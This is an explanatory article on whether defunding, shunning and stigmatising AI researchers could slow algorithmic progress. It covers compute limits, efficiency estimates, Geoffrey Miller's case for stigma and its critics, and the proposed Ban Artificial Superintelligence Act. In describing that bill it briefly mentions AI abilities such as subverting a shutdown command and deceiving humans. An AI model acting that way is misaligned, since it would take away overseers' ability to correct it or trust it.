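# Defunding, shunning and social sanction of AI researchers as a way to slow algorithmic progress

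## What does it mean to sanction AI researchers, and what is algorithmic progress?

Defunding, shunning and social sanction are ways of discouraging research without making it illegal. Funders stop paying for the work, colleagues stop hiring or inviting the people who do it, and acquaintances express their disapproval to them. Some people who think advanced AI threatens human survival want to put this pressure on researchers who make AI systems more capable. They hope to slow the discovery of better AI methods in particular, because they doubt that governments can contain the danger by controlling computer chips alone.

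Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which a government can find and inspect. But the hardware needed for a given level of ability shrinks as researchers find more efficient methods. *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to such work, describes the worst case, in which powerful AI could be trained on ordinary consumer hardware. It argues that measures against superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every mental task) would then have to become onerous and would fail sooner. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the institute that Soares leads, so the two texts are not independent.

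### Algorithmic progress and compute

Compute is the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI methods that gives the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same amount.

Suppose a company needs 1,000 chips for a month to train a model to a certain score, and then someone finds a method that halves the compute required. The company can now reach that score in two weeks, or run its chips for the full month and get a model that would previously have taken 2,000 chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the standard term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If the company also buys another 1,000 chips, its effective compute quadruples. The purchase and the method each double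 it, though only the purchase shows up in sales records and power bills.

Algorithmic progress weakens a limit on chips, as the draft treaty shows. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put every cluster larger than 16 H100s (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) under supervision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes an unsupervised cluster of that size fairly harmless. But if researchers halve the compute requirement six times, the same sixteen chips can do in about eleven days what used to take two years, and the cluster is still within the limit. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a threefold fall each year, six halvings would take a little under four years. Other estimates of the rate vary enormously.

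*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) uses benchmark records for more than 5,000 language models to trace how abilities once confined to the most advanced systems have spread to models that fit on consumer devices. Much of that spread comes from compressing models that have already been trained. The study is therefore evidence about running models on consumer hardware, but the claim about such hardware concerns training, which takes far more computing power when done from scratch.

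Efficiency gains also depend on scale. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the study behind those figures, estimates that a decade of algorithmic progress brought perhaps a twentyfold gain for someone working with 10^16 FLOP, less than the gain from better hardware over the same period. This weakens the worry about small-scale users, but only somewhat. By the treaty's figures, sixteen H100s perform 10^16 operations in under a second, so even a modest cluster works at scales where the gains are probably much larger. The size of those gains is partly guesswork, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

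In a similar case from industry, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model while US export controls kept it from getting the best chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. Better methods made up for much of the missing hardware, but the methods that helped most work best at large scale, and DeepSeek still needed a data centre.

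*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold growth in training compute, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold. Greater efficiency lets developers reach existing abilities with less compute. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* explains that a dangerous ability therefore appears first in the models of whoever spends most on compute, and smaller actors reach it later, by which time the biggest spender has developed something more dangerous. A sanction that slowed only algorithmic progress would thus delay the spread of dangerous abilities more than their first appearance, unless a limit on chips were already in force, because better algorithms would then be the main way left to advance.

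### Why ideas are harder to control than chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why chips suit regulation:

- Large clusters draw so much power that they are hard to hide.
- A seller can refuse to hand over a physical object.
- Inspectors can count chips and measure their output.
- Very few firms make them. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

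An algorithm has none of these properties. One person's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's, and copying it costs nothing. A discovery doesn't always need unusual resources, either. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the Transformer used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies could easily miss a project to develop an alternative to today's methods, because it might involve only a few people and commonly available hardware.

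Ideas do not spread instantly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given ability, and concludes that a meaningful part of efficiency is proprietary. The value of some methods becomes clear only in large, expensive experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes these from methods that help at any scale, which it predicts hardware controls would do little to slow. For methods of that second kind, the obvious alternative is to put pressure on the people who come up with them.

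### The three instruments

A social sanction is a penalty that people impose through their own conduct rather than through the law. It can be lost money, professional exclusion (shunning) or mere disapproval.

| Instrument | Who can apply it | What the target loses | What the target can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defunding | Governments, foundations, investors; customers, through a boycott | Salaries, staff and compute | Look for money elsewhere |
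| Professional exclusion | Employers, universities, journals, conference organisers, co-authors | Posts, publications, invitations, collaborators | Work with anyone who has not joined in |
| Peer disapproval | Colleagues, friends, family, the public | Standing and goodwill | Carry on as before, less comfortably |
| Legal ban, for comparison | Legislatures, police, courts | The right to do the work, and perhaps liberty | Stop, leave the country or break the law |

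People have called for each of these sanctions against AI work. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) proposed that customers stop paying for generative AI until the companies could show their systems were reliable. He does not expect human extinction, so the case for a sanction does not depend on that fear. In *Agrippa's shortform*, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum of effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many members worry about AI, asked why people doing ordinary work at OpenAI or its competitors were still welcome there, and saw a strong argument for ostracising them. Disapproval is the most common of the three sanctions and takes the least effort. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* collects examples, including Soares calling work at the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social". Disapproval becomes a stigma when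 it settles into a shared view that an occupation is shameful and attaches to everyone in it.

A legal ban works differently from social sanction. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, as Global News reported in *AI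 ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticized the definitions in November, when the bill was still only a proposal, objecting that AI already in use has the banned traits. Legislators have to answer an objection like that because a law must define in advance what it forbids. People who shun a colleague don't have to define anything. They can act immediately, without a majority or a budget, and against work that no statute could describe. But the colleague has no written rule to consult and nobody to appeal to. Other researchers, who were never the target, may also start avoiding lawful work that merely resembles his, which is known as a chilling effect.

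Law and social pressure can also reinforce each other. The draft treaty would forbid governments from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research, in effect making defunding and exclusion compulsory. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries begin with funding and publication, since most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens" and would respond if dangerous work fell outside accepted norms.

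### Who the targets are

The most direct target is the people who do capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more rather than to make them safer. This group is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. It is harder to say who belongs to this group than how large it is. Geoffrey Miller, in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, includes staff who do safety work at the companies. One person who objected to his proposal does safety work at OpenAI.

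Other people only advocate for faster AI development, and a few say they would welcome AI replacing humanity. Someone replying to Miller called people evil if they held that last view after reflection, but said of a rising researcher at an AI lab only that the work was evil and the person might not be. This distinction has some moral appeal, but it targets the wrong people if the aim is to slow research. Advocates don't run the experiments, so silencing them could slow research only indirectly, through the recruits and investors they no longer persuade.

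Sanctions can also target companies and funders. A company can close a whole research programme, which no single employee can do, and it depends on customers and recruits who might stay away. There are even fewer funders, and they may have no personal attachment to the research. Investors can put their money into something else, whereas a researcher who leaves AI may lose a career.

### What has to happen for a sanction to slow progress

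Whatever the instrument and the target, four things must all hold:

1. The sanction reaches the right people, those whose work actually moves AI methods forward.
2. They change what they do, by stopping or by moving to other work.
3. Nobody replaces them.
4. The work does not continue elsewhere, in another country, company or secret setting.

Suppose a sanction reaches half of the researchers who matter, a fifth of those stop, half of their places stay empty, and half of the lost work does not resume elsewhere. Multiplying these invented figures gives a loss of 2.5 percent of the field's research effort (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). If any one factor is zero, the total loss is also zero.

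There are reasons to worry about each of them. Criticism may reach mainly those already inclined to listen. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* sets out the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that it would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies and let reckless ones develop the technology first. The people it does reach may not change course. The OpenAI researcher who answered Miller doubted that the tactic would work and said it gave him no wish to engage with its supporters. High pay also weakens the sanction, because it keeps people in their jobs and attracts replacements for those who leave. Miller himself complains of salaries of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year.

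A purely social sanction looks weakest against displacement, in which restricted work moves elsewhere instead of ending. Disapproval in California matters little to an employer in Beijing. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that even if the United States alone halted all such work, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so their treaty makes every government responsible for work inside its borders. *Risk of AI deceleration* goes further, arguing that restriction changes only where progress occurs and who controls it. But it also concedes that researchers driven out by governments might have only the equipment that fits in a wealthy person's basement, which could slow them down. Work that moves can lose colleagues, chips and time, so the fourth condition may hold in part.

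## What are the arguments for and against stigmatising this work?

Restricted work can move elsewhere only if someone there is willing to host it. In a 2023 essay, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller imagined a backlash so broad that hardly anyone would be. He wrote the essay for a contest in which Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation, asked how likely it was that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can) would arrive by 2043. Miller thought forecasters concentrated on the technical difficulty and assumed that talent and money would keep flowing in. He argued that public anger could cut off both, and might slow AI more than even very harsh regulation.

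Miller presented the essay as a forecast and wrote that he took no position on whether a backlash would be good or bad, but he called for one in later comments. His forecast of a backlash's effects could be accurate even if a backlash is undesirable.

### Miller's forecast

Generations of films and novels have taught the public to fear AI, so on Miller's account nobody has to create the stigma from scratch. Events only have to attach the old fear to real products. He expected trouble from three directions in particular:

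- Job losses among lawyers, accountants, journalists and programmers, who are educated, politically engaged and would suddenly have time to organise. He thought this would probably provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years.
- Sexual uses of AI, such as deepfake pornography and sex robots, which would offend Christian conservatives and feminists alike.
- Violence, for example by terrorists who hack self-driving cars or stalkers who use AI to find their victims.

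Anger about deepfakes doesn't necessarily extend to researchers who find cheaper ways to train language models. Miller argues that it can spread to them through moral contagion, the tendency to treat anything near a disgusting activity as tainted too. He expects the resulting stigma to severely restrict AI research through its effects on talent, funding, suppliers and law.

Miller argues that if the public came to see AI research as evil, parents would disown researchers, spouses would divorce them, and most researchers would leave for other well-paid computing work, such as cybersecurity or games. He thinks they would be easy to drive out because they are used to admiration, unlike researchers in long-stigmatised fields such as behaviour genetics. But those fields still exist, and by his account they now consist of people whom disapproval doesn't much bother. If the same happened in AI,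 the pressure would weaken as the more sensitive researchers left.

Many investors already avoid weapons, tobacco and gambling, and Miller expects them to avoid AI too. The stigma would spread from an AI lab to its parent company, whose shares would fall until it closed or sold the lab. Closing the lab would slow research much more than selling it, since a lab can carry on under a new owner. Tobacco and gambling companies have also survived stigma because their products still make money.

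Miller extends the stigma to everyone who does business with AI companies, including chip sellers, cloud providers, banks, lawyers and caterers. The effect would depend on how easily a company could replace each of them. It can find another caterer, but losing its supply of advanced chips would be crippling. The firms that make those chips, however, earn a great deal from AI and would give up the most by refusing to sell.

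The fourth point, law, is the most plausible, because it doesn't require researchers to feel shame. Miller argues that governments were able to ban chemical weapons after the First World War, and human cloning more recently, because the public already abhorred them. American cannabis laws loosened as disapproval faded. If the stigma were strong, people would also help to enforce a ban by reporting friends and neighbours who broke it.

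Miller thought a backlash strong enough to slow AGI was fairly likely, but he gave no number. Most of the effects he describes require the public to regard AI researchers roughly as it regards sex offenders. He does not estimate what the milder disapproval that exists now would achieve.

### His call for stigma

In his later forum comments, Miller mainly argues that nobody will believe people who say an industry may kill everyone's children and then treat its employees as friends. He also thinks gentler methods have been tried for long enough. For a decade, worried people reasoned with AI developers and took jobs inside the companies to steer them, but development sped up anyway. He wants critics to use their leverage while they still have some. AI employees could regain social acceptance by quitting, blowing the whistle and joining the opposition.

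Miller argues that stigma played a part in almost every successful moral movement, including those against slavery and landmines. But examples of successful movements can't show how often stigma fails. The OpenAI researcher who objected to Miller's proposal cited PETA as a counterexample. PETA is an animal-rights group that uses similar tactics to promote veganism, and the researcher thinks they haven't had much effect.

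Another participant in the discussion objected to the timing. Calling someone evil forces onlookers to decide which side is the bad one. A movement that already has 90 percent of the public behind it can win that contest, but one with 1 percent will probably lose it, along with the credibility it needs to grow. Miller replied that most people are already worried about AI but don't know that they are the majority. In a survey that came up in their exchange, 55 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 12 percent disagreed. This shows real support for taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that people would support shunning a neighbour who works at Google.

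Most people who want to slow AI development are trying to gain time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic case: safety research takes time, and if there isn't enough time at each stage to make the next generation of AI safe, humanity will be destroyed. This applies even if AI systems do most of the safety research.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to slow AI research mainly through law. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that research would slow a lot if it were illegal, and even more if people widely understood it as work liable to kill everyone. They suppose that outlawing the publication of new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people. Such an understanding differs from stigma, because a researcher who believes the work will kill her family has a reason to stop regardless of what others think of her. Miller wants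 social pressure that also works on researchers who think he is wrong.

### Would the pressure hit the wrong companies?

Scott Alexander objects in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022) that criticism discourages the most careful companies first. He points out that people worried about AI safety helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies still took the critics' arguments seriously. In his view, the firms just behind them, such as Facebook, cared less. He asks whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He says the dates are made up, and allows that a thirty-year delay might change the answer by giving safety research time to mature.

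He also argues that the critics would lose the cooperation of the companies, which pay for safety teams, give them access to the latest models, and might agree to common rules on publishing dangerous results. The critics could lose recruits too, he argues, because most future safety researchers will come from the wider AI field, where people generally like AI research and might start to see the safety movement the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

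Alexander objects less to regulation than to shaming, and would accept rules that let only a few large companies do the research, slowly. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a later essay of his estimates that safety regulation would add at most 1 to 2 percent to training costs, while the US has about ten times as much compute as China. These figures don't help the case for stigma, because the loss would be far greater than 2 percent if stigma drove away a large share of American researchers.

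The alliance that Alexander wanted to protect also had drawbacks, which a former OpenAI researcher describes in *What just happened?*, a 2026 post about how safety researchers helped to advance AI capabilities. The post argues that fear of criticising powerful people kept the safety community from establishing openly who was deceiving themselves or lying. The researcher once voted down a forum post that criticised the community's relations with OpenAI, apparently for fear of alienating the company, and is now horrified at having done so.

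Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay, answers Alexander more directly. She doubts that AI development is an arms race in the game-theoretic sense. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player loses 1 unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. She then adds the possibility that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 units.

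| Choices | Ordinary arms race | Building always destroys everything | Building has a 50% chance of destroying everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds | Builder +9, other −10 | Builder −11, other −10 | Builder −1, other −10 |
| Both build | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |

Building is always the better choice in the ordinary race, and never is in the version with certain destruction. If the chance of destruction is 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other, holding back if the other holds back (0 beats −1) and building if the other builds (−6 beats −10). With these payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the other player does if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent.

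That threshold depends on how bad extinction is assumed to be, and Grace says the value used here is unrealistically low. The median machine-learning researcher in the survey she cites put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. At 5 percent, holding back alongside the other player is the better choice if extinction is more than 17 times as bad as losing the race, and most people would surely say it is. But if the other side is building anyway, the severity of extinction doesn't affect the best reply, because the danger exists either way. Alexander's objection still holds in that part of the model. Grace answers that players who talk to each other may both hold back, and then neither has a reason to change course.

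She also rejects the idea that pressing for a slowdown would betray the companies. She argues that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, and that many of them are worried themselves. The companies might retaliate, but that risk does not mean anyone owes them loyalty. Many people outside the safety movement could also apply the pressure without betraying anyone. This answers the worry about lost allies fairly well, but does little to address the uneven effect of shame, since outsiders' criticism is also most painful to people who are inclined to listen.

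Grace also argues, more originally, that stigma can work as a form of coordination. Some norms spread far beyond the people who believe in them, because those who fail to condemn a violation risk being condemned themselves. She gives political correctness as an example. A fairly small group of convinced people could therefore start a norm against AI research that many others would follow. Their opposition wouldn't need to be precisely targeted, because clumsy opposition slows progress too. Grace only tentatively favours trying to slow AI in the near term.

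### What hostility does to persuasion

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, would like the top AGI researchers to stop, at least until safety research has caught up, but he thinks critics should not treat them as enemies. He says that someone who hears a hostile version of the argument will dismiss it, and will then dismiss better versions later because they seem familiar. He also expects a movement built on sabotaging opponents to attract the wrong members. He recommends patient explanation, with blunter criticism only for researchers who already accept that AI could be catastrophic.

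In *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum distinguishes between external measures that constrain or reward AI researchers and measures that lead them to want beneficial AI for its own sake. Researchers' attitudes can decide whether the external measures succeed. They will help make a funding rule work if they think it is sensible, but will do only the minimum required if they resent it.

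Both arguments assume that researchers' beliefs about risk affect what they work on. *What just happened?* says instead that almost every capabilities researcher follows local incentives and power and can't seriously consider unconventional strategies. If so, patient explanation will change little, and a loss of money or prestige might change more because it alters the incentives directly. Byrnes's advice is safer if researchers are open to argument, but otherwise following it wastes precious time.

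### The benefits that delay would cost

Some opponents of stigma think this work is little to be ashamed of. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, says in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that test messages on the public and spread whichever turn people against AI. In the British study he cites, warnings of extinction largely failed, while warnings about warfare, the environment, job losses and harm to children worked better.

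That finding fits Miller's forecast, in which concerns about jobs, sex and violence produce most of the public pressure. It also makes that pressure hard to direct. A public angry about data centres and chatbots for children may get restrictions on those without affecting the search for better algorithms.

Ng cites nuclear power as a warning. He says oil companies spread exaggerated fears of it, which held back construction and led to millions of premature deaths from the air pollution of other energy sources. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes a similar case against banning advanced AI, arguing that the benefits are already tangible, with faster medical research and lower costs to come, while many of the worst dangers remain speculative.

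Suppose, for illustration, that delaying AI by a year led to a million deaths because cures came later. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000. Someone who puts that chance at 5 or 10 percent would readily accept the delay, if it really lowers the chance. Ng thinks the danger is overblown, so he would see almost no benefit to weigh against the million deaths. And if shaming mainly slowed the careful companies, it could both delay the cures and raise the risk of extinction. The benefits of AI are therefore a good argument against careless sanctions, but whether they outweigh the case for delay depends partly on how likely catastrophe is.

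### Is it fair to penalise lawful work?

AI research is lawful, but that doesn't protect it from every kind of sanction. Decent people refuse to help with many things the law permits. Nobody owes a colleague co-authorship or a dinner invitation, and a funder who thinks a project dangerous may spend the money on something else. Lawfulness does affect how far a sanction may go, though, because the researcher has broken no rule and will get no hearing.

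Miller's 2023 essay foresees some sanctions that go well beyond withdrawing help, such as landlords refusing to rent to researchers and day-care centres turning away their children. Unlike declining to work on a project, turning away a child penalises someone who has done no AI research, and does so through a service that has nothing to do with AI.

Fairness also depends on complicity, which varies a great deal within one company. People's responsibility for a harm depends on what they knew, how much they contributed and what they would have lost by refusing. A senior scientist who designs a new training method, thinks it may help to end the world and could easily find another job is more responsible than a junior engineer who has never thought about the question, but Miller condemns them equally.

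However, job titles are a poor guide to whom to shun. *What just happened?* says that WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web, attracted safety researchers partly because its leader argued that looking things up would make models more honest. It became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose success drew many billions of dollars into AI. Years later, insiders still disagree about how much the safety work contributed. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training models on human feedback at OpenAI, doubts that the technique was very important to ChatGPT. An outsider deciding whom to shun therefore has little chance of judging fairly.

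The post proposes a more modest remedy, in which people demand an honest public account of what happened and consider a researcher's willingness to give one when deciding whom to work for, fund and associate with. This penalises researchers for evasion, which they can stop without resigning.

Academic freedom also limits how far researchers can be sanctioned. It means that scholars may study, teach and publish without losing their posts for reaching unwelcome conclusions. It binds universities and governments, but gives nobody a right to a particular grant and does little for employees of frontier companies, who work on what the company chooses. Universities already restrict methods, as when an ethics committee rejects an experiment on human subjects. Most academics accept this because the committee objects to the procedure and not to what it might reveal. That distinction is hard to apply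 to algorithms, because the dangerous act may consist entirely of working out a better training method and publishing it.

Penalising an opinion is harder to justify, because the danger is in dispute and those who impose the sanction need critics to tell them if they have misjudged it. One effective altruist who opposes slowing AI has complained that the cause is becoming "sacred" and that dissent brings a strong backlash. A group that drives out such people will hear fewer objections and may take the silence for agreement. Grace describes people condemning others to avoid being condemned themselves, and this would sustain a mistaken norm as well as a sound one.

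In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to publish the view that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who says it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. By that standard, an essay that welcomes AI replacing humanity should be answered but not punished. The same standard applies to denunciations of AI researchers. Miller rejects violence and wants the stigma to stop before anyone gets hurt.

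The sanctioners may be wrong about the danger. On the median estimate in Grace's survey, AI probably won't destroy humanity, so a researcher shunned today will probably turn out not to have helped cause such a catastrophe. That alone doesn't make the sanction unjust, since societies restrict many activities over much smaller risks of mass death. But anyone sufficiently sure of a catastrophe could make the same argument, including opponents of nuclear power. One person who answered Miller worried that an apology wouldn't be enough after wrongly branding someone evil, because they would already have lost their friends and reputation. The possibility of error therefore favours penalties that are easy to reverse, such as withdrawing a grant that a foundation can restore the following year, over giving someone a reputation for evil that may last for life.

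### The legal alternative

A law could address several of these objections, because it applies to careful and reckless companies alike and sets out in advance what they may not do. On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The phrase "AI oligarchs" puts the blame on owners rather than staff, although the penalties would apply to anyone who broke the law.

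The bill that followed on 23 September would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with an advisory board of experts. Roll Call reported that companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the department could monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the rules would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms for individuals to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

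Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. An employee may want everyone to stop without thinking it useful to stop alone, much like the players in Grace's game. Miller's approach would stigmatise both men for where they work, even though their employers' names make their support for the bill more valuable.

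The law would apply only in the United States, and ITIF objects that China would continue its work and gain a strategic advantage. The sponsors respond by making international agreements and export controls part of American policy, but some people in the technology industry told Casar that they oppose a compulsory pause until such an agreement exists. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, asked for a more measured approach, while praising the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously.

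Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Miller would say that it lacks moral groundwork, because he thinks police officers and soldiers won't use force against AI developers unless they already believe the cause is right. In his view, stigma therefore has to come before an effective ban. The bill might also leave much algorithmic progress unaffected. Yudkowsky and Soares would outlaw publishing better training methods, but the sponsors' summary covers the development and deployment of AI systems and doesn't mention publishing research. If the final text followed the summary, a university group that halved the compute needed for training might be able to publish its method legally, and only funders, journals and colleagues could discourage the group from doing so.

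## How much would progress slow if researchers left?

Funders, journals and colleagues might persuade some researchers to stop. How much this would slow progress depends on how fast AI methods are improving now and how much of that improvement depends on the number of researchers. There are several estimates of the current rate of improvement, and they differ widely. Much less is known about how much of it depends on the number of researchers.

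### How fast methods have improved

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected results for more than 400 language models, of which 231, published between 2012 and 2023, came with enough information to use. Each result recorded how well a model predicted the next word in a standard collection of text, such as Wikipedia articles. The starting point of their analysis was a formula known as a scaling law:

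L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of adjustable parameters (roughly, its size) and D is the amount of text it learned from. The other symbols are constants. A bigger model or more text reduces the error. To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as increasing N and D by fixed percentages. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two gains multiply. For example, if better methods doubled the effective size of a model every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12 months, they would double effective compute every 8 months.

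Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval is wide partly because methods improved as computing budgets grew, which makes their effects hard to separate. Over nine years the central rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, though they warn that they never observe a gain of that size directly. They attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and the rest to better algorithms.

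Newer estimates range from slower than this to several times faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several. One is from Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and this year estimated a tenfold annual gain for the whole process of building a model.

| Estimate | What it covers | Annual gain in efficiency | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Initial training, 2012–2023, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
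| Ho and colleagues | Initial training, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 8 months |
| A 2025 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues | The whole process | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Anson Ho's 2026 estimate | The whole process | 10-fold | 4 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | The whole process, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a trend over time to the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. This measures how quickly latecomers can match what others have already done. It is probably the right measure for someone worried about small unsupervised clusters, but it is a weaker guide to how fast the leading companies are making new discoveries.

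*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three other halving times that agree closely: 8 months from the 2024 study, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the falling price of open models. Given these sources, the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

### Where the gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his colleagues tested the innovations themselves by removing improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain in compute efficiency, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate results.

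The study then extrapolates far beyond its experiments, to the computing budgets of 2023. At that scale, it attributes a much larger, 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, and a further 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and training data. Counted in doublings, these two changes make up 88 percent of all the progress the study could reconstruct.

If the finding is roughly right, it complicates the case for sanctions on researchers. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so measured efficiency rises when companies simply train larger Transformers. The study illustrates this with a series of increasingly large models of one modern type, whose efficiency advantage grows by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't grow compared with ordinary Transformers. This part of "algorithmic progress" would continue even if sanctions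 drove out everyone who invents algorithms, as long as companies kept buying chips.

If progress comes from a few large breakthroughs, it might depend on a few people. Preventing the next breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer could slow progress more than preventing a hundred small improvements. But critics have no way of knowing who would make that breakthrough.

### A simple model

Suppose that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the number of researchers, n, raised to some power p:

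speed = k × n^p

Speed is the number of times the required compute halves per year, and k is a constant. If a fraction f of the researchers remain, speed falls to f^p of its old value, so an eight-month halving time becomes 8 / f^p months.

| Researchers lost | Speed left if p = 0.5 | Halving time | Speed left if p = 1 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 8.4 months | 90% | 8.9 months |
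| 50% | 71% | 11 months | 50% | 16 months |
| 99.9% | 3% | 21 years | 0.1% | 667 years |

With p = 1, each researcher adds the same amount however many others there are, which would be true if no one duplicated anyone else's work. With p = 0.5, a field needs four times as many people to go twice as fast. This is more plausible when many teams are pursuing the same ideas, because if one researcher quits, someone else will probably find what she would have found. Nobody has a reliable measurement of p for AI research.

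The six halvings that would undermine the draft treaty's limit of sixteen chips take four years at the present rate. With half of all researchers gone, the halvings would take a little under six years if p is 0.5, and eight years if p is 1. Losing a tenth of the researchers would add about three to five months to the original four years.

The last row corresponds to Yudkowsky and Soares's supposition that a ban on publishing would deter 99.9 percent of people. Losing that share of the 5,000 technical staff at the top companies would leave five. A smooth curve is a poor guide to what five people would achieve, especially if they could no longer work together.

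The model also leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation, by Charles Jones, which includes this:

rate of improvement = n^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the current level of efficiency, λ has the same role as p, and a positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more work than the last. Under these assumptions, progress slows if the number of researchers stays fixed, and steady progress requires a growing workforce. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

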